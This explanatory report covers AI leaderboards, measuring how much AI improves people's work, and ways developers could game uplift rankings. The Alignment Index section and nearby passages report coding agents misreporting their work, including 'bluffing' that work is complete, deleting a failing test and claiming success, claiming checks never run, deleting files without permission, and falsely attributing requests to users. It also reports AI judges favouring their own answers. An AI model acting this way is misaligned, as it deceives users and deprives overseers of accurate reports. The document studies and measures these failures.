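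Equal weighting adds to the temptation, because a point gained on Bash Reliability raises the index as much as a point on Task Completion, and developers will work on whichever is easier. At launch, two of the five signals came from the agent's commands and tools instead of the user's reactions. Now only one of four does, so developers have less to gain from improving the agent's commands and more from pleasing the user.

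### Unfinished work presented as finished

Arena has seen agents behave in some of these ways, but has not found that developers trained them to. In its launch post, it reported that agents usually cover every part of a request, and that when they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents the work as complete when it could have admitted that it was unfinished, which Arena calls "Bluffing". Arena also describes "Bluster", in which an agent firmly pushes back against the user and then gives way under pressure.

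Users supervise their agents to some extent. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* found that after the opening message, twice as many people tightened their control as loosened it. But supervision does not reveal everything. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent removed a failing test and then told the user that it had finished converting the tests. *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers interacted with agents for two weeks, also describes agents that reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer contradicted their reports.

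On 8 October 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for such failures, the Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It counts three things:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, for example by deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, such as telling the baker that she had asked it to remove old orders.
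- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it is not.

The last label implies bluffing, but its definition also covers an agent that mistakenly reports its work as finished. The result is much the same for the user, but the remedy differs because a more capable model would make fewer such mistakes and might still bluff.

Arena reported that alignment was improving across generations of models, but that even the best sometimes claimed to have run checks they hadn't. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models placed near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The Claude models that took the first three places on the Coding Index in November included newer versions, so the two rankings are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model's skill at the work and its honesty about that work are partly separate.

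Rare failures take many sessions to measure. If Arena divided the 90,000 sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. If a model misrepresented its work in 2% of those sessions, that rate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

Arena keeps the Alignment Index separate from its main ranking, though the index could discourage bluffing if buyers looked at both together. An agent that bluffs successfully can gain on Task Completion and lose only on the Alignment Index, and its developer can choose which score to mention in a launch announcement. Subtracting proven false claims of completion from the Task Completion score would remove that choice.

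### Scores before the votes arrive

Arena has also reduced its dependence on fresh votes in ordinary battles. Since 30 July 2026 it has published AutoEval scores, which a reward model produces for new models until enough people have voted. Arena takes real prompts and answers from battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model, trained on millions of votes, scores both answers and turns the difference into a partial vote, such as 0.7 of a win for the new model. Arena then combines these partial votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the score as usual. Ranking a new model this way takes less than an hour.

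To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models that came out later. The AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. Correlations are easily high when a list includes both very strong and very weak models, so Arena's results on pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. Neither AutoEval nor human votes could separate models within 5 points of each other.

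This accuracy might not last if developers optimised for the reward model. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a live test. That would make selective publication easier, because a developer could compare hundreds of variants without waiting for votes. The more variants it compared, the more likely it would be to pick one with faults the reward model doesn't detect. Arena saw this problem in its own work on FLUX.2-dev, where predicted scores kept rising while the images got worse.

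Arena labels AutoEval scores and updates them when enough human votes arrive. Those votes should correct errors peculiar to the reward model, but they can't correct biases that voters share with it, such as a preference for long answers.

### AI judges favour their own answers

A leaderboard that replaced voters with a leading chat model as its only judge would favour that model's developer, and anyone who trained a model to imitate the judge's style. Arena found that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. At that rate, a model whose answers people preferred in 40% of comparisons would choose them itself in 68%.

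Part of such a gap could be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that strong models may choose their own answers because those answers are better. Arena's comparison of judges with people addresses much of this objection, since both see the same answers. But people also miss errors, so a judge that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

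Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) found that a model that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore compared how often a judge wrongly chose its own answer with how often it wrongly chose another model's. Only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction. The bias appears to be real, but simple tests overstate how common it is.

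Self-preference, an AI judge's bias towards its own answers, matters more when a judge has to decide whether an agent helped than when a computer counts approval clicks or command errors. On 3 December 2026 Arena published its first agent safety ranking, in which AI models judged how 15 open-weight models handled 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives compliance rates from 3.6% to 44.2%. Self-preference is unlikely to explain such a wide range, but it could affect the order of models with similar rates. Arena could guard against it by using judges from several developers, excluding each judge's verdicts on its own developer's models, and having people check a random sample.

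### No group without AI

In its announcement of Agent Mode, Arena wrote that the leaderboard shows "the downstream utility of AI agents to the people using them". Random assignment supports a narrower claim, that one model scored better on the chosen signals than another would have with similar users and tasks. Every visitor in the comparison had an agent, so the results can't show what people would have achieved without one.

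Suppose approval reliably meant a working website for the three models with approval rates of 70%, 60% and 50%. If similar bakers succeeded 30% of the time with an ordinary website builder, all three agents would be a great help. If they succeeded 80% of the time, all three would make things worse. The leaderboard would show +10, 0 and −10 in both cases.

To measure team uplift, Arena would need a group without AI and an outcome it could measure in the same way for everyone, such as whether a baker's website takes orders a week later or how many hours it took to build. Most of the signals don't apply to people who work alone, because they have no agent to praise or correct and don't click to approve their own work. The uplift would be the difference in the outcome between people with an agent and comparable people without one.

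## What team uplift is and how it is measured

Team uplift is a simple subtraction. If Y is any measure of the result, such as the number of correct answers, then:

team uplift = Y(person with AI) − Y(person alone)

A related quantity, complementarity, compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone:

complementarity = Y(person with AI) − max(Y(person alone), Y(AI alone))

For example, a bookkeeper might have to sort 100 unusual expenses into tax categories. She gets 50 right alone, an AI gets 80 right alone, and together they get 78 right. The uplift is 28, so the AI helps her a great deal. The complementarity is −2, so her employer would get slightly better results by leaving the job to the AI. This can happen if she makes the final decisions. If she fixes 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes but changes 8 of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 78 right.

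Uplift is the more useful number for someone choosing a tool for a person who will do the work anyway, perhaps because the law makes her responsible for it. Complementarity helps an employer decide whether a person and an AI should share the work at all. It is a poor basis for ranking AI systems, however, as a second, weaker AI shows:

| | AI alone | With the bookkeeper | Uplift | Complementarity |
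|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 80 | 78 | 28 | −2 |
| Second AI | 40 | 65 | 15 | 15 |

A ranking by complementarity would put the second AI on top, although the bookkeeper gets 13 fewer answers right with it.

### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

In older experiments, a person and an AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, which is called negative complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies and found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs did better than either partner alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where it outperformed people.

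The AI systems in these studies are now old. If the pattern still holds, complementarity should become rarer as AI systems overtake people at more tasks. But uplift could keep growing, because a person who accepts most of a strong AI's suggestions will do far better than she would alone.

### Centaur evaluations

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed testing AI systems together with the people who use them. They call these tests centaur evaluations, after the chess term for a human and a computer playing as a team.

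According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, the designer of a centaur evaluation has to settle who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. The page describes the outcome for AI system i with a formula borrowed from economics:

Y = f_i(K, L)

K is the computing budget, measured for example in tokens, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The person alone scores f_i(0, L), the AI alone scores f_i(K, 0), and team uplift is f_i(K, L) − f_i(0, L).

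Uplift, scored this way, depends on the budget. If the bookkeeper and the first AI get 78 answers right in 30 minutes and 81 in 40, each extra minute of her time adds an average of 0.3 right answers. An AI that begins by asking her several questions might do badly in a ten-minute test and well in a two-hour one. A leaderboard would therefore have to fix the budgets or publish a ranking for each.

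Haupt and Brynjolfsson's main reason is that developers improve what tests measure. A test that an AI takes alone rewards developers for replacing people, and it can't show whether a user could understand the AI's explanations or check its work. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that current tests mostly reward confident answers and give little credit to an AI that asks a clarifying question or admits doubt. It also cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that improving an AI's accuracy when working alone can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a complex system will fail.

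The value of a new ranking depends on how often the AI that performs best alone is also the best partner. If the two rankings nearly always agreed, the cheaper test, of the AI alone, would be enough to choose a product. The argument about developers' incentives would also be weaker, because building a better partner would be much the same as building a better replacement.

### Cost, slowness and the choice of participants

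Tests with people are slow and expensive. Researchers must get ethical approval, recruit participants and wait while they work, whereas a program can run a fixed set of questions overnight. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share infrastructure and recruit crowds, and they point to LMArena as a successful precedent. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Arena's visitors vote unpaid after reading two answers, while participants in an uplift study must complete whole tasks, and half of them may have to work without the AI they would like to use.

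A more practical suggestion in the paper is to test in three stages. Developers would screen systems with ordinary automatic tests, refine them using AI models that imitate users, and test them with real people only when they are nearly ready for release. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models probably show too little tiredness, bias and variety to replace real users.

The results also depend on who takes part. An AI might raise a beginner's score from 30 to 70 and an expert's from 85 to 88, an uplift of 40 points for the beginner and 3 for the expert. Another AI could easily rank first with experts and last with beginners. Participants also differ in how well they work with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues think researchers should learn to measure that skill first.

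Uplift also depends on how people use the AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a 2024 study of creative work by Chen and Chan, in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft, because they stuck too closely to it. A single uplift score for a model would average over both uses.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first trial that uses real programming problems and compares four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. Comparing these would measure both uplift and complementarity. They would count the problems solved and the time taken, check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, and test people without AI before and after to see whether they had learned anything.

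### The nearest attempts at an uplift leaderboard

As of late 2026, no public leaderboard appears to rank AI systems by how much they improve people's work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its centaur evaluations as still in preparation, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2026 that benchmarks still rank AI agents in isolation. Agent Arena scores real working sessions but has no comparison group working without AI.

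A few projects come close to measuring team uplift in some respects. *JobBench* (2026) chose its 130 tasks, from 35 occupations, by asking workers what they would like to hand over. Its leaderboard scores what each agent produces alone, and the best of 36 entries, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9. The tasks reflect what workers want, but the score doesn't show how much better off workers would be with the agent.

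*CentaurEval* (2025) is about people programming with AI agents. It looks for tasks that the best coding agents can't finish without guidance and that would take a person too long to do by hand. Such tasks are good for studying teamwork, but they favour teams by design, so the results can't show how often a team beats an AI in ordinary work. The tasks also need replacing once agents can do them alone.

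*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in its scoring. It ranks models by how much they help a partner, but the partner is a weaker AI model. Each model wrote advice for the same weaker model, which then did the work. In a second condition, each model did the work itself. A panel of AI judges compared the results on seven realistic tasks, with ten runs each, without knowing which model had produced them.

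The two rankings were only modestly correlated. The model that did the work best was a worse adviser than another model on five of the seven tasks. Advice often made the weaker model's work worse. On three tasks it did better with no advice than with any adviser's, and only one adviser improved its work on average. This is some evidence that an uplift ranking would differ from an ordinary one. But the ranking might be different with people, because the weaker model received a block of written advice, while a person can ignore bad advice, ask a question or have the AI do part of the job.

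### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Trials with people show what such a leaderboard would have to measure. The best known is by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The trial went as follows:

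1. The developers listed real jobs that their projects needed, such as bugs to fix. There were 246, and they took two hours on average.
2. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to use no AI if they thought it wouldn't help.
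4. They finished the job, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had worked.

Defining each job before the coin toss matters because AI can raise other measures of output without making anyone more productive. It may write longer code that does the same thing, or lead developers to split one change into three. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports research that found developers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software.

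METR measured the effect as a percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast an S of −24%, and after the trial they believed it had been −20%. The measured S was +19%, so a job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The developers' estimate after the trial implies 48 minutes. Outside experts were further off, as economists forecast −39% and machine-learning researchers forecast −38%.

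The developers timed themselves, which is a weakness, but people who think AI saves them time have little reason to exaggerate how long they worked with it. The setting explains part of the slowdown, since the projects were large and mature, had strict standards, and were already familiar to the developers. The AI tools dated from early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current ones.

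An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The Google engineers all worked on a task set by the researchers, while METR's developers worked on their own projects. A leaderboard that used only one of these designs could be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down people in the other situation.

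### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results in February 2026, from more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
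| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they suggest. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

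Between 30% and 50% of participating developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding tasks in this way hides some of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has 20 equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on ten of them and none on the rest. The true saving is 30%. If the developer withholds five of the tasks on which AI helps, the saving measured in the trial will be only 20%.

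Random assignment also could not correct for problems that arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

METR has since tried cheaper methods. In one, a METR researcher (2026) took 5,305 records of work that seven staff members had done with Claude Code, a programming agent. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the researcher compared these estimates with the time people had spent. The estimated speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it relies on a model's estimates instead of a comparison group. It also covers only tasks that people chose to give to an agent.

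METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, workers gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to her project.

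METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Comparing AI systems with each other

A leaderboard can put AI systems in order of uplift without asking anyone to work alone. If comparable people do the same tasks with systems A and B, the score of the person alone cancels out:

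uplift of A − uplift of B = Y(person with A) − Y(person with B)

METR used this approach in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

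This is probably the closest anyone has come to an uplift ranking with real people, though it has two entries and one task. Giving everyone an AI should make recruiting easier, and a fixed task stops participants from holding back work they don't want to do without AI. But the 1.8 compares two models and doesn't measure the uplift of either, so a leaderboard would still need an occasional group without AI to show whether the top system helps at all.

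The pilot also shows how hard it is to keep up with new model releases. By the time METR published it, Fable 5.2 had already replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's top model.

### What a felt benefit is worth

In METR's first trial, developers felt that AI had helped them, but METR found that it had hindered them, a gap of 39 percentage points. A leaderboard based on the developers' own estimates would have reported a clear gain. Agent Arena counts approval clicks and praise, which are also judgements by the person who has just used the AI, so they can't replace a measured result.

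Felt benefit might still rank AI systems correctly if people overestimated the benefit of each by the same amount. METR's trial didn't test this, since it compared AI with no AI rather than one system with another. The overestimate could well vary, because an agent that writes a lot of code quickly may feel faster than one that asks careful questions. Leaderboard operators could check by measuring both felt and actual benefit for a few systems and comparing the rankings.

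### How large a trial a ranking needs

Trials of affordable size leave much uncertainty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Over 39 sessions, access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of tasks.

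That result doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If about half the people in each group complete a task, a trial of this size measures the difference between the groups with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so it would often miss an uplift of 10 points.

METR's first trial had a similar margin of error, about 18 percentage points either way. If a trial with that margin directly compared an AI system that cuts working time by 25% with one that cuts it by 20%, the worse system would come out ahead about 30% of the time.

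Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 14 times as many tasks, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. One comparison would then need roughly 3,400 tasks and 6,700 hours of work. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in 2025, the wages would be about $1 million. A company of Arena's size could pay for a few such comparisons a year. Testing all 69 models and settings on its Coding Index to the same standard would cost about $35 million.

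Better study designs could reduce the cost. Giving everyone the same tasks reduces the noise from differences between tasks, and having each person use several systems on different tasks reduces the noise from differences between people. The leaderboard could also test only a few leading systems and group them into tiers, such as "clearly helps", "no clear effect" and "clearly slows people down", instead of ranking each one.

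## Which ways of gaming would carry over to a team-uplift leaderboard

Nobody runs a public leaderboard of team uplift yet. Forecasts of how developers would game one are therefore inferences from Arena's history and from medicine and education, where companies have long had a financial stake in trials with measured outcomes.

### The argument from Arena's history

The argument has three premises:

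1. A ranking that affects sales becomes a target for the companies it ranks.
2. Specific features of Arena, such as private tests with secret results, let developers raise their scores without improving their models.
3. A leaderboard of team uplift would have some of the same features.

If all three are true, developers could game an uplift leaderboard in some of the same ways, and some of them probably would.

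Economists have a standard way of describing the first premise. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark as a game in which a designer decides how much each test item counts and a developer then invests where it pays. For a single item, the best weight is:

v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the developer can improve on it, s is the variance of the random error in the score, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If x equals rs, the item should count half as much as its value alone would justify, because random error makes a cautious developer reluctant to invest. The researchers compare this to schools that teach to the test and to health care providers whose pay depends on measured performance.

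Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope that such tests will steer developers towards building better partners. An uplift leaderboard with enough influence to do that would also be worth gaming. Developers might ignore it because trials with people take weeks or months, so a new model would launch without a score, but then the leaderboard could not steer them.

One reply to the second premise is that Arena's ranking worked fairly well despite its weaknesses. One version of GPT-4 scored about 1200 in 2023, and by April 2025 a model needed more than 1417 to lead. A gap that size means the higher-rated model should win about 78% of the time, and luck in private testing could explain only a small part of it. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls model capability an important factor in Arena scores. Gaming mattered more between close competitors. Luck could add 10 to 25 points, and Meta's tuned version of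 Llama 4 ranked more than 30 places above the one people could download. Buyers usually choose among a few current models, so an uplift leaderboard could measure two years of progress accurately and still mislead them about which product to buy.

One objection to the third premise is that flattery can influence votes more easily than measured outcomes. A compliment can't make a baker's website accept orders, for example. This is a good reason to expect less flattery, but measuring outcomes doesn't stop developers from choosing which results to present, as selective reporting in medicine shows.

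*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that measured outcomes such as heart attacks and deaths. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 did. Researchers had publicly registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the researchers might once have presented as the main result. The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, since newer treatments may have had less to add. But it suggests that researchers can choose a flattering result to report even when a trial measures deaths and heart attacks.

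### What each route needs

Each of the five routes on Arena depends on a condition that an uplift leaderboard might or might not share:

| Route | Condition it needs | On an uplift leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Selective publication | Scores contain luck, and developers can hide bad ones | Worse, because trials are small |
| Substitution | Nobody checks that the tested version is the released one | About the same |
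| Tuning to voters' tastes | People judge by impressions | The same if participants rate their own benefit, weaker if others score the results blind |
| Training on the platform's data | Future tasks resemble ones the developer has seen | Worse if the operator reuses a few tasks |
| Manipulating votes | Anyone can take part cheaply and anonymously | Much weaker if the operator recruits the participants |

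These judgements are inferences from how the routes work, not findings from a real uplift leaderboard.

### Ten trials of an AI that makes no difference

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, and none of them helps or hinders anyone. It runs a separate trial of each, in which 100 people work with the variant and another 100 work alone. Let the unit be one standard deviation of individual people's results. The average of 100 people then has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. The best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high:

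1.54 × 0.14 = 0.22 standard deviations

If the developer publishes only its best trial, a useless AI will typically seem to raise performance by 0.22 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average difference of about the same size, 0.23, in the other direction: human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone. With a gain of 0.22, a random person with the AI would appear to outperform a random person without it 56% of the time. By comparison, the best of ten identical variants on Arena, with 3,000 votes each, gains about 10 points, which raises its expected win rate from 50% to only 51.4%.

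The effect of luck depends on the size of the trials:

| People in each group | Best of ten useless variants, in standard deviations | Apparent chance that a person with AI does better |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 1,800 | 0.05 | 51% |

A team-uplift leaderboard would need about 1,800 people in each group for luck to matter as little as it does on Arena. Existing trials are far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, several of which had between 8 and 100 participants. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI agents help people reproduce published research, using five participants and 20 papers. It found a significant benefit but could not establish whether the agents helped in every field or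 only in some. In education research, small studies tend to report greatly inflated effects, according to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia.

A test of statistical significance gives limited protection. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless variant has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, and with ten useless variants, the chance that at least one does is 22%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which would cut the chance for ten variants from 22% to about 2.5%. But a trial would then need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real benefit.

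Trials cost more than votes, so developers would test fewer variants. But at $50 an hour, ten two-hour trials with 200 people each would cost $200,000 in wages, which a large AI company could easily afford. In the model by Haupt and colleagues, random error discourages a developer from investing. But a developer that can hide its failures has more to gain from testing variants when trials are noisier, because noise makes the best result more impressive.

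### Flattery depends on who judges the result

If participants rate how much an AI helped them, flattery will work much as it does in battles. OpenAI's test users liked the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days. The programmers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a review which found that patients who knew which treatment they were getting exaggerated the outcomes they reported by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with patients who did not know. That is more than twice the effect of luck in the ten trials. Participants in an uplift trial will always know whether they have an AI, but a trial that compares two systems could hide which one they have, as Arena does. Hiding the names would not stop a system from flattering them.

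The alternative is to have someone else score the work without knowing who used AI. The medical evidence points to a smaller distortion from assessors knowing the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that these assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 0.23 standard deviations when the outcome was a matter of judgement, but that the difference was negligible when subjective and objective outcomes were combined. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that assessors who know the treatment probably inflate results modestly.

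Even with blind scoring, a grader comparing two business plans may recognise the AI's prose, or prefer the longer plan with more headings. Developers would then tune their models to graders' tastes instead of voters'. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length without making anyone more capable.

The safest outcomes are those that don't depend on taste, such as whether a website takes orders or a program passes tests that the participant never saw. Much office work has no such outcome, or none that is known before the trial ends. For example, a manager may not know for a year whether a business plan was good.

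### Familiar tasks, altered models and hand-picked users

Reused tasks would help developers more than old Arena prompts do. Only about 9% of Arena prompts reappeared the next month, but every task would reappear on an uplift leaderboard with a fixed set of tasks. Developers would probably see the tasks, because participants type them into the developers' models.

On a leaderboard with 20 tasks, people might solve 40% alone and 60% with a certain AI, an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the developer trains its next model on the answers to five of the tasks, people with that model will solve all five, plus 60% of the other 15. Their total rises to 70% and the uplift to 30 points, although the model is no more useful for anything else.

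An operator could prevent this by writing new tasks for each round or by letting participants bring their own work, as METR did. Scores from different rounds would then be harder to compare, so the operator would have to retest some older systems each round.

Substitution would be at least as easy as on Arena, because the result depends on the interface, tools, instructions and computing budget as well as the model's weights. Sometimes there is a good reason to test a different version from the one released. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that researchers who want to measure a model's maximum performance may need a version without its safeguards. That result would not describe the product that customers can buy. A developer might also update the model halfway through a trial, and the score would then not describe any single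 version.

False voting is the method least likely to carry over. Outsiders can do little to interfere when the operator recruits, identifies and pays the participants, and each false result would take hours of pretended work. Entering copies of a rival system would not change the ranking either, as long as each system is scored against people working alone.

The exception is a contest in which each entrant supplies its own people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists this "bring-your-own-human" format as one option for centaur evaluations. It would show what the best teams can do, but a developer could send users who had practised with its product for months. The score would then be a poor guide to how well an ordinary buyer's staff would do with the product.

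### Ways to raise uplift that votes do not offer

Uplift is a difference, so a developer can also raise it by choosing a weak comparison group. The bookkeeper who gets 78 of 100 expenses right with a new AI might do quite well with other tools:

| What she uses instead of the new AI | Right answers | Uplift from the new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 28 |
| Ordinary tax software | 60 | 18 |
| Last year's AI | 74 | 4 |

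All three uplift figures are correct, but an office that already pays for last year's AI needs the smallest one. A developer could choose a weak baseline less visibly by comparing its product with a rival's AI run on a cheap setting.

The comparison group can also change during a trial. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that people who know they are not getting the new treatment drop out more often than those who are getting it. If the most able participants are the first to refuse to work without AI, the remaining group will look weaker and the uplift will look larger. Cheating reduces the measured uplift instead, by about a quarter if a quarter of the people who are supposed to work without AI secretly use an equally good one.

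**Tasks and participants.** *CentaurEval* selected programming tasks that AI could hardly ever finish alone. Software engineers solved 20% of them without AI and 30% with it, while the AI alone solved none. A different choice of tasks could have produced almost any uplift. A developer that picked the tasks would favour those its model does well and people do badly. It could also favour beginners as participants, since they often have more to gain than experts.

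A developer could also game the leaderboard through its choice of units. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish uplift as a ratio alongside the underlying scores. A ratio alone makes gains on very hard tasks look enormous. An improvement from 2% to 10% is a fivefold gain, while one from 50% to 80% is only a 1.6-fold gain, even though it adds 30 percentage points rather than 8.

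**Coaching.** According to interviews in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, study participants with access to an AI often use it less than researchers expect, and some may not know that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Some studies therefore begin with training. This is reasonable if buyers will train their staff in the same way. It becomes gaming if a developer's own experts spend a day coaching the participants who use its model, and the developer then credits the whole gain to the model. The coaching might even teach participants how to do the task itself, which would have helped them without any AI.

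**Lost skills.** An AI may raise today's results while leaving people less able to work without it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites several recent studies of this, including Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance*. A trial that ends with the task would not detect this loss, and a later trial might count it as a benefit. If bookkeepers who have relied on AI for two years get only 40 expenses right without it instead of 50, but still get 78 right with it, the uplift grows from 28 to 38 even though their work with the AI is no better. An operator could catch this by testing people without AI before the trial and again some months later, though many would drop out in between.

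### When the AI does all the work

A ranking by uplift can reward an AI that leaves its user nothing to do. If an AI gets 95 of the 100 expenses right on its own, the bookkeeper can copy its answers and score 95, which is 45 more than she scores without it. For an employer who only wants the expenses sorted, that gain is real and the AI deserves credit for it. But it misleads readers who think the AI has made her a better bookkeeper, or who need someone able to explain the figures to a tax inspector.

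Complementarity exposes this. The bookkeeper adds nothing to what this AI achieves alone, so its complementarity is zero.

But a developer can also raise complementarity by making its AI worse at working alone. The AI that scores 80 alone and 78 with the bookkeeper has a complementarity of −2. If the developer changes it so that it won't finish a job without a person's approval, it might score 0 alone and still score 78 with her. Its complementarity would then rise to 28, although it would help her no more than before.

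A sensible compromise is to rank by uplift and publish the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks developers to report all three. Readers who want a partner rather than a replacement could then see that the AI scored 95 with or without the bookkeeper. Reporting the minutes she spent as well would show how much time the AI saved her.

### Six rules and what they would cost

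The following rules would close or narrow most of these routes:

| Rule | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register each trial before it starts, with its main outcome and comparison group | Hidden trials, and outcomes chosen afterwards | Rivals learn about products early |
| Publish every result | Selective publication | Developers may volunteer fewer models |
| Test a fixed version that the public can use | Substitution | No score on launch day |
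| Have an independent body run the trials | Weak comparisons, easy tasks and unequal coaching | Someone else has to pay |
| Test winners again on new participants | Lucky results | Another trial, and weeks of delay |
| Score the outcomes blind | Flattery, and graders who favour one side | Extra graders, and work that is hard to disguise |

Drug researchers have the longest experience with the first two. A 2007 US law and later regulations require them to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report summary results within a year of completion, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

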